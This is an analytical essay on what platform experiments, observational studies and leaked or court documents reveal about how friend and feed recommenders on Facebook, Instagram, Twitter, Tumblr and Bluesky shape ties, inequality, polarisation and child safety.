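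Longer experiments haven't consistently found larger effects. Piccardi and colleagues found a change after a week, whereas three months of the chronological feed produced no detectable change in 2020. People's earlier use of the algorithm may matter more than the length of the experiment. People in the 2020 studies had accumulated friends, pages and groups under the old algorithm, and they kept them when their feeds became chronological. Gauthier and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the earlier null results. It is plausible, but they tested it on X, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment on Facebook by giving the algorithm to people who had never used it.

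All these experiments also changed some people's feeds while almost everyone else's stayed the same, so politicians, professional posters and the participants' friends kept writing for the usual algorithm. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized trials are poorly suited to outcomes such as the polarization of a whole society, because people influence one another. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because less polarized users would share fewer polarizing posts and people who post for a living would have a reason to become more constructive.

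That may be right, but in the model of Ana and Dina, a trial on individuals can either overstate or understate the effects of changing everyone's feed. With a tie of weight 1, their opinions settle at 0.33 and −0.33. Suppose an experiment doubles the weight of Dina's posts in Ana's feed and leaves Dina's feed alone. Ana's opinion moves to 0, and Dina's moves to −0.50 because Ana now pulls her less strongly toward the other side. If the platform doubled the weight for both women, they would settle at 0.20 and −0.20. A survey of Ana alone would therefore exaggerate how moderate she would become under the new feed, and would miss that the experiment had made Dina more extreme. The experiment would also understate how far the platform could bring them together, since the distance between them falls from 0.67 to 0.50 when only Ana's feed changes and to 0.40 when both do.

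## What studies of live networks found without an experiment

Researchers who observe a live network can study a change that reached every user at once, which was not possible in the platform experiments. But they have no control group, and the network would have kept changing without the software.

Counting accepted suggestions can overstate the software's effect. If Ana accepts a suggestion to befriend Eve, and both already know Ben and Cai, they might have become friends anyway. The count can also understate the effect, if Ana ignores the suggestion but remembers Eve's name and looks her up the next day. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) argues that observational studies cannot isolate the effects of recommendations, because platforms release other features, outside events intervene, and people who use recommendations differ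 from people who don't. Researchers have looked for comparisons that rule out at least some of these other explanations.

### The launch of "Who to Follow"

Twitter released "Who to Follow" to all its users over about a week, starting on July 30, 2010. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su and colleagues compared the four weeks before the release with the four weeks after. Users created 7.7 million ties a day before and 9.5 million after, an increase of more than a fifth. Gradual growth can't explain such a sudden jump, and the jump remained when the researchers adjusted for the number of users and the day of the week. Twitter released no other major product at the time.

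Accounts at every level of popularity gained followers faster, but the most popular benefited much more. Daily growth rose by roughly 15 percent for accounts with up to 10,000 followers and by about 50 percent for those with more than 100,000.

The software did not have to favor famous accounts disproportionately to produce this gap. In the random-walk model, it suggests accounts roughly in proportion to their followers, so it should add about the same percentage to every account's following each day. But popular accounts were growing more slowly to begin with. Before the launch, accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers gained about 0.3 percent a day, and accounts with more than a million gained about 0.1 percent. If suggestions add 0.05 percentage points to both, the smaller account grows a sixth faster than before and the larger one grows half as fast again. In general, if an account with x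 followers gains g(x) new ones a day by itself and suggestions add cx, its relative boost is

$$\frac{cx}{g(x)}$$

This rises with x whenever natural growth is less than proportional to popularity.

Popular accounts may grow slowly because each of their followers connects them to fewer new people. An account with 1,000 followers typically had about a million followers of followers, or 1,000 for each follower. An account with a million followers had about ten million, or ten for each.

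Users widened the gap by accepting suggestions of the most popular accounts at more than three times the average rate. This figure is from October 2015 because the logs from 2010 no longer existed. By 2015 Twitter was suggesting the most popular accounts less often per follower, probably because its engineers had adjusted the software to increase diversity.

The network as a whole changed less than one might expect from these figures. The share of new ties that went to accounts with more than 10,000 followers rose from 25 to 29 percent. One-way ties also became slightly more common, since famous people rarely follow back. The share of new ties that eventually became mutual fell from 38 percent before the launch to 36 percent afterward.

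Su and colleagues warn that some of the additional ties would have formed later anyway. They add that without a recommender, people might have used published lists of accounts to follow, which could have concentrated attention even more.

### The jump in Facebook friendships

Facebook introduced "People You May Know" on March 26, 2008. Malik and Pfeffer (2016), in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, studied its effect using records that other researchers had collected from Facebook's New Orleans network. They fitted one curve to the daily figures before the launch and another to those after it, and took the gap between the curves at the launch date as the effect. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that the earlier trend would have continued smoothly without the feature.

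Before the launch, users together formed an average of 314 ties a day. The estimated jump ranged from 201 to 356 ties a day, depending on the type of curve and how closely it followed the daily figures. The average number of triangles each new tie completed rose by 64 percent, from about six to almost ten. When the researchers tested other dates for a similar break in triangles per tie, they found one only within a few days of the launch.

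The records covered about half of the network's users, and about 41 percent of the entries had no date. Malik and Pfeffer assumed that the undated ties had existed from the start. These gaps make the exact counts uncertain, but they could have created the jump only if they changed abruptly around the time of the launch, which seems unlikely.

It is harder to know how long the effect lasted. An earlier analysis of the same data by Zignani and colleagues, summarized by Malik and Pfeffer, found that 60 percent of the increase came from pairs of users who could have connected more than six months earlier. Much of the surge therefore came from a backlog of pairs who had both been on Facebook for some time. A recommender can clear that backlog only once, so the increase at launch is a poor guide to how many ties it adds in an ordinary month years later.

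### How the launches compare with the models

On Twitter, too, the median number of triangles completed by each new tie rose after the launch, from five to seven. Su and colleagues explain that friend-of-friend recommenders favor people connected to a user by many two-step paths. Ferrara and colleagues' simulated recommender does the same, unlike Zhang and colleagues' random one.

More triangles per tie does not always mean higher clustering, because each new tie also creates new pairs of people with a friend in common. But in the Facebook data, the daily change in clustering also showed a clear break at the launch. Malik and Pfeffer did not estimate the size of that break.

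Software is not the main reason that social networks are clustered. Before Twitter introduced its "Who to Follow" recommendations, 72 percent of new ties on the site completed at least one triangle, and the share rose only to 75 percent afterward. *Local network growth* (2026) explains that triangles accumulate in any network where most new ties connect people to friends of friends, whether or not an algorithm introduces them. Researchers therefore can't infer from high clustering that a recommender caused it.

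The evidence on inequality fits the models less well. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, friend-of-friend suggestions favored popular members less than natural growth did, so they made ties more equal while they were in use. On Twitter, suggestions favored popular accounts more than natural growth did. Ferrara and colleagues' model also assumes that people attract ties in proportion to the number they already have, but Twitter's popular accounts grew more slowly than this assumption predicts. A model that gets natural growth wrong can also be wrong about whether suggestions make ties more or less equal, even if it represents the software correctly.

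Su and colleagues' phrase "the rich get richer" can mislead, because the most popular accounts still had the lowest percentage growth after the launch. In the example above, the larger account grows by 0.15 percent a day and the smaller by 0.35 percent, so the ratio between them keeps shrinking, at practically the same speed as without suggestions. Su and colleagues compared growth rates but did not calculate a Gini coefficient for the whole network, so their study doesn't show whether overall inequality rose.

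### Matching users on Tumblr

Aiello and Barbieri (2017), in *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*, distinguished people who followed a suggestion on the blogging site Tumblr from people who found an account by themselves, which isn't possible using only a launch date. Tumblr's logs recorded which suggestions each user saw, and the researchers counted a tie as recommended if the user created it shortly after seeing the suggestion.

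The median recommended account had about ten times as many followers as the median account that users found by themselves. Its contacts also overlapped about four times as much with the user's, as measured by the Jaccard index. Recommended accounts tended to be closer to the people a user already followed, and were much less likely to connect the user to a separate group of people.

Timing could explain part of such a difference. The researchers also studied the photo site Flickr, where they had no data on recommendations, and found that on both sites people followed popular accounts early and friends of friends later. If users accepted most suggestions in their first weeks, recommended accounts would look popular even if the software didn't favor popular accounts. But recommended accounts were still more popular when the researchers compared ties added at the same stage of a network's growth.

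To find out whether suggestions lead everyone to the same accounts, Aiello and Barbieri grouped users who had joined Tumblr within 30 days of each other and had followed the same first accounts in the same order. They then looked at the next account each user followed. Within each group, they compared users who had followed a recommended account with those who had found one by themselves. They measured variety by normalized entropy:

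$$H=-\frac{\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)}{\log_2 N}$$

N is the number of users and p(x) is the share of them who chose account x. H is 1 if eight users choose eight different accounts and 0 if they all choose the same one. H is 0.5 if four choose one account, two choose a second and two choose a third.

Across about 25,000 groups, users who followed a recommendation made more varied choices than those who did not. This held whether the users had one account in common or as many as five. The software favored popular accounts, but people choosing without it can concentrate on even fewer. Tumblr reshuffled its list at every visit, so similar users saw different names. Aiello and Barbieri suggest that this may explain the result, as may the wider choice that a recommender offers compared with browsing.

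Diversity in this result means how much one person's contacts differ from another's, so Ana's contacts can differ more from Ben's while also being more closely connected to one another. The matching did not remove every difference between users, because people chose whether to follow a recommendation, and two people with the same first three contacts may still have different tastes. The researchers tested only the next one or two ties, and they caution that sites where people follow their interests may differ from sites such as Facebook, where people mostly connect with those they know.

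### Evidence from Bluesky

These studies describe software from 2008 to 2015. Platforms have since changed their methods, but Dantas Franco and colleagues note that platforms still publicly say they base suggestions on shared connections and common interests. The older results therefore probably show the direction of today's effects more reliably than their size.

Outsiders often lack the data to repeat such work. According to *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), researchers would need TikTok's own logs to separate the algorithm's influence on a post's reach from the audience's behavior. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used test accounts that automatically followed Twitter's suggestions, but such accounts can't show which suggestions real people would accept.

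Bluesky, a platform similar to X, makes its users' follows and likes public. *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (Failla, Mesina and Rossetti, 2026) used records from 2023, when most people saw a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers found 22 million cases in which a user liked, reposted, quoted or replied to a post that came from someone they did not follow and that no one they followed had passed on. Users followed the post's author within 30 days in 11.9 percent of cases when the author was two steps away in the network, and in 3.3 percent when the author was farther away. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how active and well connected the user was, but nearby authors may have been more relevant to the user.

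People on Bluesky thus preferred nearby accounts even without a ranking algorithm choosing most of the posts they saw. If the same is true elsewhere, a feed full of strangers' posts will change what people see more than whom they follow. It could still create many new ties, since 3.3 percent of the nine million distant pairs in this study is about 300,000.

Bluesky users can also suggest accounts to each other. In June 2024 the platform introduced starter packs, lists of up to 150 accounts that any user can compile and others can follow with one click. In *Bootstrapping Social Networks*, Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2025) estimate that the packs had created 309 million ties by the end of 2024, a fifth of all those on the platform, although only about 4 percent of users had followed a whole pack.

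Balduf and colleagues matched accounts in starter packs with accounts outside them that were similar in age, followers and activity. After four weeks, those in packs had gained 85 percent more new followers than their matches. This estimate may be too high, because the researchers did not match accounts on how fast they had recently been growing. A journalist whose following was already rising quickly would be more likely to be added to a pack and also more likely to keep gaining followers.

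Accounts that appeared in many packs were already popular before the feature existed, and the gap between them and less popular accounts widened over time. This supports Su and colleagues' warning that lists compiled by people can also concentrate attention. Replacing a platform's algorithm with human curators would not necessarily spread followers more evenly.

It's less clear whether packs connect separate communities. Balduf and colleagues removed all the ties that packs had created and found that the largest connected part of the network barely shrank, from 16.61 million to 16.58 million accounts. They conclude that packs mainly tighten existing communities. But accounts still had an average of 50 ties each, so the network would probably have stayed connected even if many of the removed ties had linked different communities. *Who Belongs Together?* (2026) finds that members of a pack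 often follow one another, but that people who follow one member typically follow few of the others. Packs can therefore introduce users to new accounts even when the members already follow one another.

### Online ties and local social life

Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues (2026), in *Socializing Alone*, asked whether people in the US spend less time with their neighbors when residents of their county have Facebook friends in socially similar counties. Simply comparing counties would be misleading, because the politics, income or age of a county's residents could affect both the county's online ties and its social life.

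A dispute between Google and Facebook allowed a better comparison. New Facebook users could import their email contacts and befriend those already on the site. In November 2010 Google stopped Facebook from importing Gmail contacts automatically, because Facebook would not share its own data in return. Users of Yahoo and Hotmail could still import theirs. The difference lasted until April 2012, when Facebook removed the feature. In the meantime, two Gmail users had more trouble finding each other on Facebook.

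The researchers estimated the popularity of each email service from Google searches. For counties i and j, they calculated

$$G_{ij}=g_i g_j-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(y_i y_j+h_i h_j\right)$$

where g, y and h are the popularity of Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail. Suppose the favorite service in each county scores 0.6 and the other two score 0.2. If both counties favor Gmail, G is 0.32. If one favors Gmail and the other Yahoo, it is 0.04. Pairs of counties with a high G during the dispute had fewer Facebook ties in 2016.

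For each county, Enikolopov and colleagues then took the average G with socially dissimilar counties and subtracted the average G with similar ones. They call the difference the homophily shock. A high value means the dispute obstructed ties to dissimilar places more than ties to similar ones, which pushed the county toward a more homophilic network.

| Outcome in Enikolopov and colleagues' study | Change when the shock is one standard deviation larger |
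|---|---|
| Similarity of the counties where Facebook friends live, 2016 | +0.31 standard deviations |
| Visits to Facebook, 2016 | +20.3% |
| Visits to other social media, 2016 | −10.3% |
| Visits to bars and restaurants, 2019 | −6.7% |
| Ties between richer and poorer residents, 2022 | −0.17 standard deviations |
| Chance that two voters support the same party, 2020 | −0.24 standard deviations |

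The paper's headline figure is a larger fall in visits to bars and restaurants, about 25 percent, for an increase of one standard deviation in online homophily. That increase is about three times what the shock produced. (Dividing 6.7 by 0.31 gives about 22 percent, so the published figure may come from another version of the calculation.) Scaling up the effect this way assumes that the dispute affected local life only by changing how similar people's online friends were. In support of this assumption, the researchers found no significant effect on the total number of Facebook ties.

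They also calculated the shock using the popularity of email services before the dispute, when it should have had no effect, and found none. The effect on voting first appeared in 2016. These checks make it less likely that counties with many Gmail users were already different. But the shock also depends on which places a county resembles, and so on the county's own characteristics. The researchers controlled for many social and political traits, but they can't rule out the influence of a trait they didn't measure.

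Residents of counties with a larger shock became less likely to call themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans, even though their networks became more homophilic. Enikolopov and colleagues suggest that online ties replaced conversations with neighbors, who may be even more alike politically than online friends. If so, a recommender that encouraged homophily could weaken local ties without producing the polarization that many models predict.

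The study concludes that friend recommendation algorithms have important long-term effects on networks, but it provides less evidence about algorithms than this implies. The feature that Google disrupted was an address-book import, which needs no model of whom a user might like. The study also dates Facebook's switch to algorithmic suggestions to 2012, although "People You May Know" had been running since 2008. The dispute does show that a temporary obstacle to finding certain people can shape a network for years. The effect on online homophily was as large in 2020 as in 2016, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' simulations the extra homophily faded after the suggestions stopped.

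The results for restaurants, friendships and voting are about homophilic online networks, whatever made them homophilic. They would apply to a friend recommender only if it gave people more similar friends than they would have found without it, and the study does not test whether Facebook's did.

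## Harms recorded in company documents and court evidence

Lawsuits and leaks have revealed test results, presentations, emails and chat messages that Meta's employees wrote for one another. Some of these concern matters that outsiders could hardly study. For example, Meta could count how often its own software had suggested children to suspected abusers or the reverse, but no ethics board would let a university introduce them to each other to study the effects.

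The people who release such documents choose them for a purpose. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 and accused the company of putting profit before safety, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Lawyers for school districts suing Meta quote many more in Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief meant to persuade a judge that the case should go to trial. In *From the Courtroom to Congress* (2026), Bridgette Norring, who campaigns for stricter laws after losing a son to fentanyl poisoning, gave the US Senate a packet of documents under headings that describe the companies as "predatory."

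A document chosen in this way can still be accurate, but readers often can't see how an employee calculated a number, whether colleagues disagreed, or what the company did next. Employees writing privately had little reason to make Meta look bad, but those on safety teams were competing with other teams for staff and executives' attention, which gave them a reason to pick alarming figures.

A trial tests this evidence further because the company can question witnesses and call its own. The fullest test so far was New Mexico's case against Meta. The state accused Meta of misleading the public about risks to children and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. After a jury trial and a second trial without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court issued the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law,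 and Judgment, Order, and Decree* on August 6, 2026. He agreed that Meta had substantially contributed to a nuisance. The findings on how Meta's software connected adults with children rest mainly on two internal documents and a former employee's testimony.

### Instagram's suggestions to suspected groomers

In June 2019, Meta's staff studied the accounts that Instagram suggested to people they had identified as groomers, adults who win a child's trust in order to abuse the child. Biedscheid quotes their result: "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens."

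The 26 percent figure alone doesn't show that the software favored teenagers, because software that picked accounts at random would also have suggested some. In March 2024, New Mexico had about 195,000 monthly Instagram users aged 13 to 17 and 1.03 million adult users, so about 16 percent of random suggestions within the state would have been teenagers. If half of Instagram's users had been teenagers, 26 percent would have meant that the software suggested teenagers to groomers less often than random selection would have.

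Meta's staff had made a better comparison in a June 2019 report, which the Federal Trade Commission presented at its antitrust trial against Meta. Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025) reports that minors made up 27 percent of the accounts suggested to groomers, almost four times the 7 percent for all adults. The one-point difference from the judge's figure may arise because one counts teenagers and the other minors.

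The same report covered 3.7 million complaints about inappropriate comments, and 54 percent of the minors who complained were reporting an adult. That figure is less alarming when compared with adults' share of Instagram's users, which was about 84 percent in New Mexico in 2024. If the proportion was similar across Instagram in 2019, minors reported other minors more often than their share of users would predict, probably because they interact with one another more.

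The report also found that Instagram had suggested about 2 million minors to groomers within three months, and that 22 percent of the suggestions led to a follow request. Norring multiplies these figures to conclude that roughly 440,000 children received such requests. But the 22 percent is a share of suggestions, and Instagram may have suggested the same child several times. If it suggested each child to five groomers, and each suggestion independently had a 22 percent chance of leading to a request, about 71 percent of the children would have received at least one. If a few children received most of the requests, the number of children who received any could be far below 440,000.

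Lieff Cabraser dates these figures to 2023, but the wording matches the 2019 report, so the later date is probably a mistake. If the figures were from 2023, they would be evidence that Instagram was still suggesting minors to groomers at this rate after Meta had introduced several protections.

The brief also cites a later internal audit, from 2022, which found that Instagram's "Accounts You May Follow" had suggested 1.4 million potential offenders to teenagers in a single day. The word "potential" matters because software that flags suspicious accounts will flag some innocent ones. The brief doesn't give the error rate or the total number of accounts that Instagram suggested to teenagers that day.

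*New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Brian Levine, an expert witness for New Mexico, testified about another document. It described about 8 million accounts known to have had inappropriate interactions with children. About 31 percent of those accounts' friends were minors. Levine said the account holders had found these friends through the recommendation algorithm. The percentage alone can't establish that, because people who seek out children would have many young friends even on a platform without suggestions.

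### Why the software made these suggestions

Nobody at Meta had to intend this result. Suppose Ines and Karl each follow the same ten members of a youth swimming team. Ines is the mother of one of the swimmers, and Karl has a sexual interest in children. A model that recommends accounts similar to those a person already follows will suggest more young swimmers to both. It predicts what each is likely to follow from a log of their clicks, which doesn't record their motives.

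In their own tests, Meta's staff found in 2019 that people who followed minors' accounts would receive suggestions of similar accounts, and photos of teenagers on Instagram's Explore page. In a test described in Norring's packet, Instagram put a minor among its top suggestions for an account that behaved like a groomer's. The staff recorded the cause as "The recommendation algorithms worked as intended." Arturo Béjar, a former director of engineering at Meta, testified in New Mexico that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, and would be equally good at it if someone's interest was little girls.

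The same process could produce the difference between 27 and 7 percent even if the software applied the same rule to all adults. Meta told PYMNTS that "groomers" meant accounts it eventually removed for breaking its policies. Such accounts had often contacted minors, which would have led the software to suggest more minors to them. Some adults may also have contacted minors because Instagram had suggested them. The percentages don't show whether the contact or the suggestions came first, but in either case the software gave people who had already behaved badly more opportunities to do so.

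Facebook's objective makes the problem worse. According to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, the software predicts, among other outcomes, how likely a user is to send someone a friend request and then send more requests from the same row of suggestions. An adult who sends requests to one teenager after another scores well on this measure. The software also considers how many requests the suggested person has declined, which may protect teenagers who turn down many strangers but would do less for a teenager who has just joined and declined nobody.

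Friend-of-friend suggestions could add to this effect. If three pupils in a class of 25 accept Karl and all the pupils are friends with one another, Karl has three friends in common with each of the other 22. Both the common-neighbour count and Adamic–Adar would then move those 22 up Karl's list of suggestions. The pupils would also see familiar names beside Karl's request. In an experiment by Mosleh and colleagues, this cue made people on X more likely to follow a stranger back.

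Biedscheid concluded that Meta's features suggest vulnerable children to adult predators, and predators to children, when the algorithms predict that this will lead to engagement. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified for the state, said that Meta could give these algorithms other goals. According to an internal presentation from June 2023, "Teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms."

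### What the 80 percent figure means

The second document in the judge's findings is an October 2020 chat in which an employee wrote that Facebook's People You May Know "was responsible for 80% of violating adult/minor connections." That figure is the share of those connections that began with a suggestion, whereas the percentage in the 2019 Instagram report is the share of suggestions that were minors.

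To know whether suggested connections were more dangerous than others, one would need the share of all friendships between adults and minors that began with a suggestion. Call that share b, and let a be the share of harmful connections that did. A suggested connection is then more likely to be harmful than any other by a factor of

$$\frac{a\,(1-b)}{b\,(1-a)}$$

| Share of all adult–minor friendships that began with a suggestion (b) | Risk of a suggested connection relative to others, if a is 80% |
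|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 |
| 70% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.4 |

The published evidence does not include the share of all Facebook friendships that come from People You May Know. The feature may produce most friendships of every kind, in which case the 80 percent figure would not show that its connections are unusually risky. The figure would still matter as a count, because if the employee was right, four out of five harmful connections came through one feature that Meta controlled. Meta could then have prevented many of them by no longer suggesting adults and minors to each other. Some of these adults would have found the same children by searching, but a search usually requires a name, which strangers don't have.

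Other accounts give 75 percent. beSpacific's *Facebook and Instagram’s algorithms facilitated child sexual harassment*, which reposts a news report about a 2021 Meta document, says one employee estimated that the feature was responsible for 75 percent of all inappropriate contact between adults and minors. Contact is broader than connection, because an adult can message a child without becoming a friend. The two employees may also have used data from different periods. Neither statement includes a calculation, so the figures are best read as informed estimates that the feature was responsible for most inappropriate contacts or connections.

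### Private accounts and growth

Meta's staff also considered protecting teenagers by making their accounts private by default, so that strangers would need permission to see their posts. In late 2019, a Meta researcher interviewed people in Los Angeles, almost all of whom thought younger users should start with a private account. The researcher recommended the change. Lieff Cabraser traces what happened next through emails and testimony.

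At Meta's request, its growth team estimated that making teenagers' accounts private by default would lose Instagram 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. Meta also estimated internally that private accounts would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages, or about 1,300 a year for each user lost. Some of these interactions would have been minor, such as spam, and others sexual. In April 2020 the company decided against new default settings. A plan to introduce them that September also failed, which an employee attributed to "growth concerns" in a message in Norring's packet.

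Meta's researchers wrote in April 2020 that restricting contact with strangers would have a drawback, because it would remove an important way for new users to form good connections. But the brief also quotes a request from leadership for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made," so the researchers' note is weak evidence of why the company made its decision.

The episode is relevant to friend recommenders because the company based both decisions on the same measure of success. That measure counts a connection made through a suggestion as growth and one prevented by a private account as a loss, regardless of who the other person is. Teams could weigh safety against growth only if someone with authority decided how much growth to give up. In September 2020, a member of the growth team wrote that the team had the capacity to keep regulators away and teenagers engaged, but not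 to make teenagers safe, though the writer called safety important too.

### Meta's defence and later protections

Meta mainly objects to how the evidence was selected. It told the Associated Press that New Mexico's complaint relied on "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents" (Ortutay, 2024, *Meta’s ‘historical reluctance’ to protect children on Instagram laid bare*). When the 2019 figures appeared at the antitrust trial, the company said the FTC's documents were out of context and years old. Guy Rosen, its chief information security officer, testified that the whole industry faces these problems and that no other company had invested as much in solving them.

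The company also points to a series of changes:

- In 2018 it began work to restrict suggestions for potentially suspicious adults.
- In March 2021 Instagram announced limits on messages from people over 19 to minors.
- Also in 2021, it introduced software to identify adults who had behaved suspiciously, for example by getting blocked by a teenager, and to stop suggesting them to teenagers or teenagers to them.
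- In September 2024 it launched Teen Accounts, which are private by default and accept messages only from people the teenager is already connected to. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

Later documents cast doubt on how well the earlier changes worked. Lieff Cabraser quotes an internal statement that People You May Know was still suggesting minors to potentially suspicious adults, and those adults to minors, through at least the end of 2023. According to Levine's testimony, Kevin Martin, a senior policy executive, listed the company's limits on contact between adults and children in a 2023 email and wrote that they had never been enforced. KEYT reports that Meta's spokesman said in December 2023 that employees' concerns had prompted new work to avoid suggesting teenagers to suspicious adults.

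These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a filter for suspicious adults can exist and still miss many of them, or work on Instagram and not on Facebook. The filter also acts late, since an adult whom a teenager has blocked has already reached at least one teenager. A rule against suggesting any adult to an unconnected minor would avoid this delay, because it depends only on age. But it works only if the platform knows people's ages, and a 2018 internal report that Levine read to the jury said Instagram did not collect them. Such a rule also makes contact within families harder. Meta's early reason for allowing more contact was that it did not want to keep parents and older relatives from reaching children, though a 2020 internal report called this reasoning "less than compelling."

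It's unclear how well Teen Accounts work. Researchers in a study described by Time found that Instagram still suggested that teenagers follow adults they didn't know, and still let adults message teenagers who didn't follow them. Meta disputes the study. Biedscheid found that the company had made significant improvements during the case, but made some of them compulsory and banned it from suggesting minors to unconnected adults.

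The judge also acknowledged that Meta's platforms are valuable to many people in New Mexico. People use them to keep up with friends and family, members of marginalized groups use them to find communities they may lack nearby, and small businesses use them to reach customers. Some of these benefits depend on introductions between strangers, so the judge tried to remove one kind of introduction without closing the feature to everyone.

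### Suggestions of extremist groups

The best-known internal finding about group suggestions comes from a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook: "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools." The *Wall Street Journal* published it in May 2020. Lee had found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups. Most of the joins came from two features, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover," and Lee concluded that Facebook's recommendation systems made the problem grow.

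The figure comes from research about Germany, and the newspaper's account gives no evidence that the percentage was the same elsewhere. People often quote the figure as if it described Facebook worldwide or at the time of publication. Facebook replied that it had learned a lot since 2016 and was no longer the same company.

Like the 80 percent figure, this one lacks a comparison. If Facebook's tools also produced 64 percent of joins to other groups, such as gardening clubs, they did not favor extremist groups. If they produced half of all joins, the formula above gives a factor of 1.8, so a suggested join would have been almost twice as likely as any other join to involve an extremist group. Both cases are consistent with Lee's conclusion that the tools helped extremist groups grow, but only in the second would they have helped extremist groups more than others.

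Recommendation software could plausibly promote such groups because their members tend to be very active. The *Journal* reported that a small number of hyperactive users had a disproportionate influence on the German groups. Software that ranks groups by expected participation will place a group with constant arguments above a quiet one. Overlapping membership can also lead to suggestions. If 300 of the 1,000 members of a large parenting group also belong to a conspiracy group of 500, the Jaccard index is 300/1,200, or 0.25, the same as for Ana's running and cycling clubs. The software could then suggest the conspiracy group to a parent with no interest in conspiracies.

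In the summer of 2019 a Facebook researcher tested what the site would suggest to a new user. The researcher created an account for "Carol Smith," a fictional conservative mother in North Carolina who was interested in politics, parenting and Christianity and followed Fox News and Donald Trump. NBC News reported in October 2021, from the documents Haugen had leaked, that within two days Facebook was suggesting groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers in government and the media. The account never joined the groups, but within a week its feed was full of groups and pages that had broken Facebook's rules.

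A test account can show what the software suggests to a user with certain interests, but not how many real people with those interests received the same suggestions or how many accepted them. Carol also had no established circle of friends, so the software had little information about her beyond the pages she followed. Facebook told NBC that the test was a study of one hypothetical user and had helped inform its decision to remove QAnon from the platform. The company made that decision in October 2020, more than a year after the test.

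Later that month, Mark Zuckerberg told a Senate committee that Facebook had stopped suggesting political groups ahead of the US election. In January 2021 he announced that the company would make the change permanent and extend it worldwide. Earlier that month, The Markup, a news organization that collected data from a panel of Facebook users, found that Facebook was still suggesting political groups to some of them.

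Groups can grow even when a platform stops suggesting them. After the 2020 US election, Facebook groups using the slogan "Stop the Steal" spread quickly to oppose the result. An internal Facebook report, published by BuzzFeed News in April 2021, attributed much of their growth to invitations, many of them from a small number of very active members. Bluesky's starter packs are a milder example of people building ties quickly by recommending accounts to one another. Facebook also designed the invitation feature and could limit how many invitations one person sends, but that would be a different change from switching off a recommender.

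### The 2018 change to Facebook's feed

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favor "meaningful social interactions," with more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and news outlets. He argued that contact with people one cares about is better for well-being than passively watching videos, and predicted that the change would reduce the time people spent on Facebook. The company had a further motive, according to documents that Haugen leaked and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in September 2021: staff had seen comments and other interactions decline during 2017 and feared that people might eventually stop using the platform.

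The newspaper also published the weights. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth five, and a significant comment was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied these points according to how close the two people were, so an exchange between friends counted more than one between strangers.

Suppose the software predicts how Ana will respond to a holiday photo from Ben and to a political article Dina shared. For simplicity, this example leaves out the closeness multipliers.

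| Post | Chance of a like (1 point) | Chance of a reaction (5 points) | Chance of a significant comment (30 points) | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's photograph | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Dina's article | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.20 |

Ana is almost twice as likely to respond to the photograph, but the article ranks higher because it is more likely to start an argument. If a comment were worth five points, the two posts would score the same. The article also counts as a post from a friend, although a stranger wrote it. So a formula intended to bring friends closer could fill the feed with whatever friends were arguing about.

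Facebook's data scientists later wrote that the company's new algorithm had unhealthy side effects on political and news content, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed what they published. Staff of one party in Poland estimated that their posts had gone from 50 percent negative to 80 percent negative because of the algorithm.

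The parties' complaints are weaker evidence than the data on reshares. A politician who runs an unpleasant campaign has a reason to blame Facebook for it, and negative campaigning has other causes. But the complaints point to an effect that experiments on individual users miss, because people who write for an audience adapt to the feed that most readers see.

Staff proposed several corrections. One was to remove a part of the formula that promoted posts the software predicted people would share and others would then comment on. Facebook did this for political and health content in the spring of 2020. According to an internal message, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to other topics if doing so would materially reduce meaningful social interactions, the measure that was causing the problem. The company had reasons to protect its usage figures, since the leaked documents record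 shrinking engagement in the United States and Europe and a loss of young users, as Fortune (2021) reported.

The *Washington Post* reported in October 2021 that after Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020, people saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on the platform did not fall. Piccardi and colleagues later found a similar result on X, where demoting hostile political posts did not significantly reduce use.

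Meta replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is true, but the staff had claimed only that the new weights rewarded angry and misleading posts. Meta has better support from the randomised experiments of 2020, in which removing reshared posts from people's feeds for three months had no detectable effect on their political opinions. A feed can therefore become nastier without measurably changing its readers' political opinions.

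### Harm from ties, posts and time

The three cases involve different kinds of harm, and a remedy for one may not help with another. A limit on screen time would not prevent an introduction between a child and a groomer, which takes only a moment. Blocking such introductions would not reduce the quarreling in a feed.

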